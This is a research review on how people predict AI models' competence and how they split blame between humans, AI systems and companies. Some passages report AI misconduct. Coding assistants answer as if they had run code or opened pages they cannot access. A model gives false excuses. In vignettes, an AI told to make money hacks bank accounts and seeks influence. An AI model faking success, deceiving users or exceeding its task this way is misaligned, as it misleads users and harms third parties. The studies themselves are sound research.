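On average, people predicted ChatGPT's performance almost correctly, but they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. They expected its performance to drop much more than it did as problems got harder, when in fact it barely dropped.

Forecasts for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply with difficulty as forecasts for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that much of this difference comes from people's high opinion of machines' ability at maths, rather than from doubt that problems hard for people are also hard for ChatGPT. Among the 10% of participants who were most optimistic about people, forecasts fell by only 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty. Someone who thinks a person or machine is very good will expect it to cope with most hard problems.

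The participants also updated their forecasts as the ability model predicts. Each of them forecast an agent's result on one of the hardest problems, saw how the same agent had done on a different problem, and then forecast again. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem raised the forecast about 13 points more than seeing it solve an easy one. Seeing it fail on a hard problem lowered the forecast about 5 points less than seeing it fail on an easy one. The second effect is fairly weak, and both were larger when the agent was a person.

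The participants may have been reasonable. They knew little about ChatGPT, and Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error. A person who ignored difficulty and learned about each kind of task separately would eventually form more accurate beliefs, but she might need many more observations.

The model is also old. Newer ones are far better at maths and would probably solve nearly all of these problems, so the flat 82% probably doesn't describe current systems. Dreyfuss and Raux claim only that people rely on human difficulty even when it is a useless guide. ChatGPT's later improvement doesn't weaken the experiment's support for this claim, although people who have used chatbots for several years might reason differently from people in 2023.

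### All or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that projection can keep people from correcting a mistaken belief about a system, even when they see many of its results. Suppose a manager can give easy tasks and hard tasks to either people or an AI system, and the AI is better only at the hard ones. If she tries it on the hard tasks and sees it beat people, she concludes that it has more ability. The ability model ranks agents in the same order on every task, so she expects the AI to do better on the easy tasks too and gives it those as well. If she had instead tried it on the easy tasks and seen it do worse than people, she would have given it neither kind. She might also never try it, and so never see results that could change her mind. In their model, a manager who projects completely never settles on using the AI for only one kind of task.

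To test this, they set up a choice in which it was best to use the AI for only some tasks. People had solved 78% of one set of maths problems and 23% of another, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI, 30 for each set, and learned after each choice whether the one they picked had succeeded. They then chose who would solve ten more problems of each type.

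For 59 participants, the AI had a name (Morgan), a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For 58 others, it was a "black box" that the instructions described without human references. Dreyfuss and Raux expected people to project less onto the black box.

| Final choice | Morgan | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both sets | 34% | 15% |
| AI for the hard set only (best) | 55% | 73% |

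A humanlike presentation roughly doubled over-adoption, even though everyone had seen the results of 60 choices. The groups were small, and the difference in over-adoption was about eleven people. In an earlier sample of 309, people also over-adopted less with the black box, but they did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample misjudged which problems were harder for humans, so for the second sample they labelled the two sets as grade-school and high-school problems.

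People also expected less of the AI from the start when it was presented as a black box. This explains at most part of the result, because a significant difference remained after the researchers controlled for initial expectations.

Over-adoption also lowered the expected score only slightly here. With ten problems of each type, using the AI only for the hard ones gives an expected 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 correct answers, using it for everything gives 13.2, and never using it gives 10.1. People might have paid more attention to the easy set if using the AI for everything had lowered their scores more.

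### The parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot whose errors varied in how humanlike they were. Dewey is run by ParentData, a website about pregnancy and parenting, and matches each question to a library of answers checked by people. Its answers are therefore sound, but sometimes they answer a different question. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install one, or which brand of baby food is best. Neither answer helps her, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

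The researchers searched real conversations for pairs like this, in which two users had asked the same thing and received equally useless answers. Parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in that way. In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw three good answers followed by two useless ones. About half saw useless answers that were the more reasonable misunderstanding in their pair, and the rest saw the less reasonable ones.

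Unreasonable errors reduced parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable errors did, and their trust by 75% more. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of articles, 39% of the parents who had seen unreasonable errors chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used Dewey. Because so few people used it, the choice of link is much better evidence.

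If a human adviser answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food, parents would have good reason to doubt everything else he told them. When Dewey makes the same mistake, it has only matched the question to the wrong answer, and most of its answers are very useful. But the parents in the experiment couldn't know how Dewey matched questions to answers. They had seen it go badly wrong twice in five conversations, and an answer on the wrong subject at least suggests that the program isn't checking its output.

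### Choosing where to use a model

Developers usually compare models on a fixed set of test questions. In ordinary use, people choose the questions, and they tend to choose ones they think the model can answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows that this selection can change which model is better.

Let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. On a fixed test, where question x has weight p(x), the model's score is

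Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

If people decide what to ask, the weights depend on the model. Vafa and colleagues write them as h(x | f), so performance in use is

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

A better model answers more questions correctly, but it may also lead people to ask questions that it gets wrong. Which questions people ask depends on the human generalisation function, b(x | x′, f). This is how likely a person thinks model f is to answer question x correctly, once they have seen its answer to another question, x′. They might use the model only where b is above some threshold.

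In their example, one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second model gets everything right that the first does, and more. But people nearly always learn single-variable calculus first, so a user who sees the model solve multivariable problems may conclude that it can do all of maths. With equal numbers of each kind of question, the results would be:

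| | Arithmetic-only model | Model with some calculus |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed test | 33% | 67% |
| What people use it for | Arithmetic | All three subjects |
| Score in use | 100% | 67% |

Whether this makes the calculus model worse depends on how much harm errors do. Suppose there is one question of each kind, a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer loses c points. The arithmetic-only model scores 1 and the more capable calculus model scores 2 − c, so the calculus model does worse only when a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. This would be true of medical advice, but probably not of birthday present suggestions.

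Vafa and colleagues also prove that for any two models like these, some pattern of use would put the weaker one ahead, as long as neither gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof doesn't show that people use models that way. To find out how people generalise in practice, Vafa and colleagues ran a large survey.

### Nearly nineteen thousand judgements

The survey collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task, including maths, law and moral reasoning. Each time, a participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants kept their original estimate. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, would not affect what people thought of a model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore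 trained a program to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds and mostly asked about those.

People's reactions were fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model from 2018, predicted which pairs would change people's beliefs with a score of 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. BERT predicted that wrong answers would change people's minds more often than right ones. The effect of an answer could also depend on the question's difficulty. If a model correctly answered a basic question about colour, people would probably not change their view of its ability in chemistry, but they were more likely to if it answered wrongly. The ability model predicts this asymmetry.

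Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs and compared them with eight models' actual answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best (0.569, compared with 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model). When the user needed to be 99% confident before relying on a model, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca).

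Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when the stakes are high. The evidence for this ranking is thin, because all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and simulated beliefs. In this high-stakes setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. People would give even those answers about a 60% chance of being right, for weak and strong models alike. It seems safer to conclude that people were about as bad at predicting GPT-4's mistakes as those of much weaker models.

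In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in Nature in 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared several generations of language models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, and had people rate how hard the questions were. Unlike Dreyfuss and Raux, they found that models did better on questions that people found easier. But the models made some mistakes at every level of difficulty, even the easiest. The newer models also refused fewer questions and instead gave plausible wrong answers, which people checking them often missed.

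Human difficulty can therefore help predict a model's average performance, but it doesn't show a user how easy a task must be before she can safely stop checking. The two studies' findings about averages may differ because they used different tasks. School maths problems vary mostly in what a pupil needs to have been taught, and ChatGPT had been trained on material from every grade. Adding longer numbers is harder for a language model for some of the same reasons it is harder for a person.

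### Do newer models generalise as people expect?

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated Vafa and colleagues' survey with models from 2025 or 2026. Later work suggests that models still extend what they have learned differently from people, but the studies disagree about how. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that a model's behaviour on a new question depends more on whether the wording resembles text it has seen than on whether the meaning is similar. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), the models seemed to rely more on meaning than people did. People readily extended a grammatical pattern to an invented verb even when they didn't associate any meaning with it. The papers studied different tasks, so they could both be right, but together they don't offer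 a simple rule for predicting a model's performance that could replace judging by how hard a question is for people.

Researchers, like other people, can generalise too far from a model's successes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's answers to a psychology experiment resemble people's, researchers may expect the same in related experiments. It cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which had compared models with people on new scenarios.

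Jagged errors may follow patterns that people could learn. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes a network trained to make predictions that depended on an underlying sum. Researchers could read the right sum from the network's internal activity on 97–98% of the boards it was given, but the network often put the sum in the wrong category when it was close to a cut-off. Some of the network's failures had no such explanation. A user who knew about the cut-offs could predict many of the errors, but she would be unlikely to discover the cut-offs by asking which boards looked hard.

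### Errors that people can learn to expect

If people judge machines by the ability model, they should be less willing to rely on a machine that fails at easy tasks than on one that fails at hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected this partly because of Dreyfuss and Raux's results. They preregistered the hypothesis, but their experiment did not support it.

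The study's 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with a branch. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each one. They earned 50 cents if they got to use it and the diagram was correct. The rules made it best to bid what the chance was worth to them.

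| What participants had seen | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One error | $0.27 |
| Three errors | $0.24 |
| Five errors | $0.21 |
| Errors on easy diagrams | $0.23 |
| Errors on hard diagrams | $0.25 |

More errors clearly led to lower bids, but the effect of difficulty was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.16). It was no larger when people had seen several errors.

This is evidence against a large effect on use, though a difference of a cent or two could easily have gone undetected. The bids may also be an insensitive measure. Participants who saw one error had just watched the tool succeed nine times in ten. Someone who expected that success rate to continue and didn't mind risk should have been willing to pay nearly 45 cents. People bid much less, perhaps because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and weren't sure they could. Someone who noticed that the tool failed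 only on simple diagrams could also bid less for those and more for complex ones, which would leave her average bid unchanged.

Other measures in the same experiment do show some effect. Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI's usefulness significantly more than errors on hard ones. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams also bid less than those who saw five on hard diagrams. Anthis and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, so it needs repeating. If it is right, people who hear a lot about AI may have stopped expecting it to do well on easy tasks.

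Anthis and colleagues explain the null result by distinguishing two properties of an error pattern. *Alignment* is how well the pattern matches what the user expected, and *clarity* is how certain the user is about what the tool can and can't do. Alignment helps users reach clarity sooner because they need fewer examples to confirm what they already thought. But users can also reach clarity through experience if the pattern is easy to notice. For example, a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, and this doesn't bother people because they know what it can and can't do.

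In the experiment, a pattern of failing on simple tasks was about as easy to notice as a pattern of failing on complex ones, so the pattern was probably similarly clear to both groups. Users might react quite differently to errors with a hidden cause, such as an unusual character in a label, or with no pattern at all. Anthis and colleagues expect such errors to reduce use more than errors on easy tasks do, but they have not yet tested this.

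This could also help reconcile their result with Dreyfuss and Raux's. Parents who saw Dewey answer the wrong question had no way to tell when it would do so again. In the maths experiment, the coloured borders around the problems made the two sets easy to tell apart, and after 60 choices most people in both groups used the AI for the right set. An odd pattern of errors seems most harmful when people have seen little of it or can't work it out.

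### Carrying beliefs from one task to the next

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied how people's beliefs about a general-purpose assistant change as they move from one kind of task to another. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted its answers to give it a fixed accuracy on each task.

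People carried part of their estimate of the assistant's accuracy from one task to the next. If someone's final estimate on one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate on the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Two people who finished the grammar task at 90% and 60% would start travel planning with estimates about 9 to 12 points apart. Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. So someone who moves from a task the assistant does well to one it does badly will tend to overestimate its accuracy at first and correct that estimate too slowly.

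Biswas and colleagues consider a complete reset rational, but some carry-over is justified if assistants that are good at grammar also tend to be good at planning trips, just as a person's own choice is some evidence about what others will choose. Carrying over the same amount between any two tasks would be a mistake. Vafa and colleagues' participants didn't do this, since a single answer usually had no effect on their view of an unrelated question. A long run of answers may affect people's opinion of the assistant as a whole, while a single answer may affect only their opinion of it on that subject.

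People can also generalise from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people who had worked with one poorly performing algorithm were less willing to use unrelated ones.

In most of these experiments, people learned for certain whether the machine had succeeded, but ordinary users often don't. O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, examined 11,429 conversations about Python programming with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. In at least 450 of them, the user asked for something the assistant couldn't do, such as open a web page, run code or remember an earlier session. Some of these users may have been testing the assistant, but others probably assumed it could do what they asked. The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of cases, and sometimes answered as if it had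 done the task. Among the most common kinds of request, it refused least often where such an answer was easiest to make up. A user who believed one of these answers would count it as a success and trust the assistant more the next time.

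## How people assign blame, and what changes with a machine

When a machine makes a mistake, its user may rely on it less. If the mistake hurts someone, people also ask who is to blame. People assign blame to one another in a fairly orderly way, and psychologists have tested how they assign it to robots, self-driving cars and AI agents. The results seem to conflict, since people blame the machine more than the human in some experiments and less in others.

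### The path to blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, break the judgement into steps, which they call the path model. Someone who is deciding whom to blame, whether in a courtroom or at a kitchen table, does the following:

1. She notices an event that broke a norm.
2. She asks whether an agent caused it. If none did, she may be angry or sad, but she has nobody to blame.
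3. She asks whether the agent acted intentionally.
4. If so, she considers the agent's reasons. Self-defence reduces blame, for example, and a selfish motive increases it.
5. If not, she asks whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and whether it could have (capacity). Capacity includes being able to foresee the event as well as being physically able to stop it.

People don't always go through the steps one at a time. Someone who hears about a school shooting knows at once that a person did it on purpose and without a good reason. Where the facts are less clear, following the steps in order saves effort. People know from a driver's role that he had to look out for pedestrians, but to judge his capacity they must find out what he could see and how quickly he could stop.

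Blaming someone requires more justification than judging an action wrong. Malle and colleagues point out that people can call an action wrong without saying why, but can't acceptably say that someone deserves blame and then refuse to give a reason. Blame can do a lot of damage, so others expect the blamer to have evidence about what the person did, knew or intended. Malle and colleagues call this evidence "warrant".

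In the May collision, the car broke a norm by moving before the officer waved it on, and it at least partly caused the crash. But Malle and colleagues hold that an agent is open to blame only if it can understand and remember norms and intentionally adjust its behaviour to them, which is why people don't blame infants. Two people who agree on every fact about the crash could therefore need different evidence to assign blame, depending on whether they think the car meets this condition. Someone who thinks it does will ask about the car's reasons, and "the intersection looked clear" is a poor excuse from a driver who has been told to wait. Someone who thinks it doesn't will look for a person or company to blame instead. Nobody at Waymo intended the crash, so that person will ask whether its engineers should and could have foreseen that traffic might hide an officer.

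Psychologists disagree about whether people assign blame only after weighing the evidence. Alicke's *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (2000) argues that people react to a harmful event immediately and then review the evidence in a way that favours blaming someone. *Moral, Cognitive, and Social* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012) calls such accounts "blame-early" and those in which blame follows the evidence "blame-late". Spellman's *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* suggests that judgements of blame and of cause may repeatedly change each other. If Alicke is right, someone who already distrusts driverless cars may decide that a Waymo crash was foreseeable because she wants to blame the company.

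### Finding the cause

To blame an agent, people first have to connect it to the event. The social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that they do this by covariation, which means looking for something that is present when the effect occurs and absent when it doesn't. He distinguished three kinds of information. Consensus is whether others behave the same way in the situation, distinctiveness is whether the agent behaves this way only in that situation, and consistency is whether it does so every time. For a car that rolls forward at an intersection, they would work like this:

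| Do other cars do it here? | Does this car do it only here? | Does it do it here every time? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | The car |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The intersection |
| No | Yes | No | Something that happened that day |

With a driverless car, the answer depends on which other cars the observer compares it with. Most human drivers would have waited for the officer, so comparing the Waymo car with them suggests that the car was the cause. If the observer compares it with other Waymo cars running the same software, which would probably have rolled forward too, the cause seems to be the intersection. This second comparison is misleading because covariation can reveal only causes that differ between the cases, and the software is the same in all of them.

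Observers also seldom have good information about consensus, and may assume that others would do what they would have done themselves, as the students in the sandwich-board study did.

Another way to find a cause is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it, which lawyers call the but-for test. *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, by Lagnado and Gerstenberg, begins with a council election in Kentucky in which Bobby McDonald and his opponent tied at 669 votes each. McDonald's wife hadn't voted. She had phoned him ten minutes before the polls closed to say she hadn't had time, and he had told her not to bother. He would have won if she had voted for him, but he didn't blame her, because she worked nights and was training as a nurse. In the path model's terms, she caused the tie but had little capacity to prevent it.

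The but-for test gives odd results when there are more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins by 5 votes to 2, she would still have won without any one of her supporters, so none of them passes the test. Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018), in *Lucky or clever?*, use a solution by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which measures how close an action came to being decisive:

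pivotality = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the action decided the outcome. In a 4–3 vote, N is 0 and each winning vote has a pivotality of 1. In a 5–2 vote, one other supporter would have to switch sides, so N is 1 and each winning vote has a pivotality of 1/2. The same measure applies to faults in a machine. If a dirty camera and a software bug would each have been enough to make a car miss an officer, repairing only one would not have prevented the miss, so each has a pivotality of 1/2.

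People also blame someone more readily when they can easily imagine how he could have prevented the harm. Malle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to a precaution, such as putting on a seat belt. After a software failure, the precaution is often obvious because the company has just announced it as the fix.

### Comparing an action with what was expected

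Pivotality says nothing about what sort of agent someone is. Gerstenberg and colleagues add this by asking how an action changes the judge's expectations:

responsibility = α + w₁ × (change in expected performance) + w₂ × pivotality

The change is how well the judge expects the agent to do in future after seeing what it did, minus how well she expected it to do before. If the outcome is bad, the further her expectation falls, the more she blames the agent. The constants α, w₁ and w₂ are fitted to people's ratings, and in these experiments the two factors were about equally important.

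Gerstenberg and colleagues tested whether surprising actions simply attract more blame and more credit. They had 83 people judge either goalkeepers facing penalties or game-show contestants guessing which colour a spinner would land on. All the players knew the odds. In both games, players got more blame when they chose the less likely option and failed. But goalkeepers got more credit for saving a shot in the unlikely direction, while contestants got less credit for correctly guessing the unlikely colour. A goalkeeper who makes such a save may be good at reading strikers, whereas a contestant who wins by betting against the odds probably made a bad decision and got lucky.

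So the judge needs some idea of what the agent could be like, and with a new machine she may have none. Suppose one judge knows nothing about how often a driverless car obeys police officers, and another has watched it do so 18 times out of 18. Then it fails once. By the rule that Dawes used to estimate a proportion, their expectations change as follows:

| Judge | Expected before | Expected after | Fall | Below a 99% standard |
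|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 points | 65.7 points |
| Has seen 18 successes | 95% | 90.5% | 4.5 points | 8.5 points |

The second judge is more surprised by the failure, but the first changes her mind about the car more because she had so little evidence about it before. If blame depends on how far a judge's expectations fall, the first judge will blame the car more, even though she knows less about it.

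The last column uses a different standard. Gerstenberg and colleagues note that people can compare Tom's behaviour either with what they expected of Tom or with what they expect of a reasonable person. If a careful driver would obey the officer 99% of the time, both judges find the car worse than it should be. People may well hold a machine to this human standard when they have no specific expectation of it.

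Someone who assumes that the car is like an experienced driver can also blame too little. She will attribute one failure to bad luck, as she would with a good driver, even though the car may fail every time a truck hides an officer. After the failure, she should expect much less of the car when its view is blocked and almost the same otherwise, a difference that a single overall expectation doesn't capture well.

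The expectation also has to be about a particular person or thing. One car's failure is evidence about every car with the same software. Once an update fixes the fault, the failure is no longer evidence about any of those cars, but it is still evidence about how carefully the company tests its software. The participants in these experiments judged only human players with known odds, so they had none of these difficulties.

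### Can blame be addressed to a machine?

Blaming someone usually involves more than forming a private opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives as a typical example someone who resents a wrong and rebukes the person who did it. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson describes resentment as a response to the ill will or indifference that a person's conduct shows, and as an expression of a demand for better treatment. People suspend resentment towards a small child or a man with severe delusions, whom they try to manage or help instead.

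Gary Watson concluded in 1987 that blame makes sense only if the person blamed can understand the demand it expresses. Michael McKenna compared blame to conversation in *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012). In his account, a wrong shows something about how much the wrongdoer cares, blame is the reply, and the wrongdoer can answer with an apology, an excuse or a justification. Ordinary blame often works like this. An article in In-Mind, a psychology magazine, describes how accused people offer explanations and counterarguments, and how their accusers then adjust how much they blame them.

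An empty robotaxi cannot understand a pedestrian's complaint. A language model is a harder case because it can say which norm it broke, apologise and explain itself.

However, an excuse is useful only if it is some evidence of what happened. Karvonen and colleagues' trained model was about as likely to say that a user's opinion had swayed it when this was false as when it was true, so its excuses would be no reason to blame it less. An apology also normally commits the person apologizing to doing better, and a model that keeps no record of the conversation can't remember the commitment. For Strawson, the most important question is whether the mistake showed indifference to the user. A fluent apology is weak evidence about that, because a model can write one whether or not it cares about anything.

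One objection to the conversational view is that blame doesn't need an answer, since people blame the dead. Its defenders can reply that a dead person could at least have understood the complaint when alive. A practical defense of blaming machines is that criticism changes what a language model does next. But a neutral instruction would often work just as well, and then there is little reason to call the criticism blame.

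People can blame a company even when they mention only its machine. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, recalls that in 2020 Stanford's medical centre gave early Covid vaccine doses to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident doctors, while some administrators and remote workers made the list. Its leaders apologised and attributed the mistake to "very complex algorithms". At least 100 residents protested, and some chanted "Algorithm sucks". Unlike the algorithm, the hospital's leaders could respond to the protesters, apologise and change the list.

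The reply helps to correct mistaken blame. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* explains that communities demand evidence for blame to limit the harm it does. Someone accused unfairly will usually demand that evidence too. A machine loses nothing when people blame it, and Joo thinks this can make it a convenient target. Companies may also have little reason to correct people who blame the product instead of the managers.

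### The user, the AI and the hacked bank accounts

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on how people divide blame between an AI system and the humans involved. In the first, 50 people from Britain and the United States read about a user who told an AI to make money. The AI did so by hacking bank accounts, which the user hadn't suggested. On scales from 0 to 100, participants blamed the AI more than the user (78.4 against 45). They also thought the AI had contributed more to the losses (80.4 against 42.2) and had been better able to foresee them (67.9 against 38.1).

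The second experiment varied who decided what:

| Who decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

These results mostly fit the path model. A user who orders a hack intends it, but if he asks only for money, he doesn't intend a hack and people have to judge whether he should have foreseen what the AI would do. More surprisingly, when the AI decided by itself to seek power and wanted the money to increase its influence (the last row), participants blamed it no more, and the user no less, than when the user had asked for money. They seem to have cared mainly about who chose to hack the accounts. Some may also have given the user a middling score because they had to give a number and weren't sure what to put.

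Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Comparing the two experiments shows how much blame people gave a human and an AI for playing the same part:

| Part in the story | Played by a human | Played by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the accounts as ordered | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
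| Chose to hack the accounts | 94 | 74 |

Participants gave the AI 20 to 40 points less blame than a human in every part. When an AI chose to hack, they blamed it more than its user, but less than they would have blamed a human for the same choice. The difference was largest for following orders, perhaps because a person can refuse to hack a bank and people doubt that an AI can. The comparison isn't perfect, because Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups of participants separately, and the groups' average ages were about 38 and 45.

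The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer learned from tests that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors, and a malicious user then ordered the hacking. Participants blamed the user most and thought the developer was best able to foresee the harm. In the other version, the developer skipped the tests, and the user asked only for money and left the AI unsupervised. Participants saw the developer and the AI as about equally important causes, although the developer had done nothing since releasing the system.

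The developer's presence lowered blame ratings for the user, especially in the second version, but hardly changed those for the AI. This is odd, because leaving an AI unsupervised ought to make a user look worse. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could have blamed the developer without blaming the user any less.

The way a story describes the AI can affect how much people blame the user. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his blame fell from 50 to 28, though he had done the same thing. The language model got 70 and the tool 79. Adding possible culprits to a story seems to reduce the user's blame, even if they are parts of the same machine.

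### Two drivers in one car

In Carro and Lagnado's stories, the human and the AI usually did different things. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2020) examines cars in which a human and a machine shared the same job. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. A pedestrian died in every story.

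In some of the stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver wrongly took over and hit the pedestrian. People blamed the driver who had made the mistake, and it made little difference whether that was the human or the machine. In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene. Both had then made a mistake, and people blamed the human more:

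| Experiment | Participants | Extra blame for the human (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 786 | 16.9 points |
| Second | 382 | 17.5 points |
| Choice between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 points |
| Stories written like newspaper reports | 375 | 10.7 points |
| The same, with a representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

The first three rows combine ratings of blame and of causal responsibility. Ratings for the machine include ratings for the company that made it, because some participants judged the car and others judged the company.

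Awad and colleagues worry that juries will let manufacturers off too lightly when both drivers make mistakes. The effect went in the same direction in all five experiments, but it was very small, at 2.6 points, in the largest and most representative sample. So the risk of a biased jury may be small too, unless something about a real case makes the effect larger.

People also seemed to blame a machine less when the other driver was human. A machine that was the main driver got a blame score of 57 when its backup was human, and 68 when its backup was another machine. Pivotality doesn't explain this, because either driver could have saved the pedestrian in both cases. Awad and colleagues leave the reason open. People may hesitate to treat a machine as a full agent when a person is available to blame.

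Something similar may have happened after a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in May 2016 and killed its driver. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed a white trailer against a bright sky. Awad and colleagues recall that the press mostly blamed the driver, and rumours spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this. Alicke's theory predicts this sort of mistake, in which people accept a weak story because it supports the blame they have already assigned.

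*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 628 people judged humans and machines that each acted autonomously in driving, medicine or war. Participants blamed an agent more if it had broken a norm, and the increase was about the same for humans and machines. In the third experiment, the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whichever of them was human.

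Supervision may explain the difference from Awad's results. In Awad's cars, one driver always had to watch the other, whereas Meier and colleagues' agents acted independently. But Awad's participants blamed the human more even when he was the main driver and the machine was supposed to watch him. Alternatively, people may expect anyone in a driver's seat to watch the road, whatever the machine is doing, and so think the human has an obligation that the machine lacks. Or there may be little to explain, if the true difference is nearer to 2.6 points than to 17.

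### Different norms for robots

The path model starts with a broken norm, and people don't always apply the same norms to robots as to humans. In *Which robot am I thinking about?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016) used a dilemma in which four people will die unless a human or robot sacrifices another person. Participants blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, but they blamed a robot more for doing nothing. This confirmed a 2015 result. Participants mostly imagined a mechanical robot, so it didn't need to look human for people to blame it.

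Even within this one dilemma, whether people blame robots more than humans depends on whether the agent acts, because doing nothing follows the norm people apply to humans but breaks the one they apply to robots.

People don't always want robots to save as many lives as possible. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people in which the choice was whom to rescue, and doing nothing was not an option. Participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident. Perhaps, in the first dilemma, people want robots to act rather than do nothing.

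### Splitting the blame

People also blame a machine more if it seems to have a mind. According to *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, earlier researchers found that people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machine-like one when a task went wrong. They also gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when that behaviour did not directly contribute to the result.

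Joo tested whether people shift blame from humans to a machine that seems to have a mind. In her first study, 180 people read about incidents based on real events, such as software that labelled photos of Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility among four parties, on average giving 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. People who attributed more of a mind to the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

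In two further studies, Joo described the AI to some participants as if it were a person, with a name and hobbies:

| Measure | Party | AI with a personality | Plain AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings from 1 to 7 | AI | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| | Company | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Share of 100% | AI | 10% | 6% |
| | Company | 23% | 29% |

Participants blamed the AI more when it had a personality, both when they divided a fixed total of blame and when they rated each party on a separate scale. The company got less blame only when participants divided a fixed total. On separate scales its rating rose slightly, though the increase could be chance. When shares must add up to 100%, a larger share for the AI has to reduce someone else's, so a smaller share for the company doesn't show that people thought it less guilty.

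The evidence that the company in particular benefited is also weak. Joo reports a p-value of 0.045 from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction the researcher expected. She hadn't predicted which party would benefit, so a two-tailed test would be more appropriate and would give a p-value of about 0.09.

### Why the results differ

Researchers who ask whether people blame machines more may compare a machine with a human in the same story, or with a human who does the same thing in another story. The role swap shows that an AI can get more blame than its user but less than a human in its place. Two experiments that seem to contradict each other may therefore have used different comparisons.

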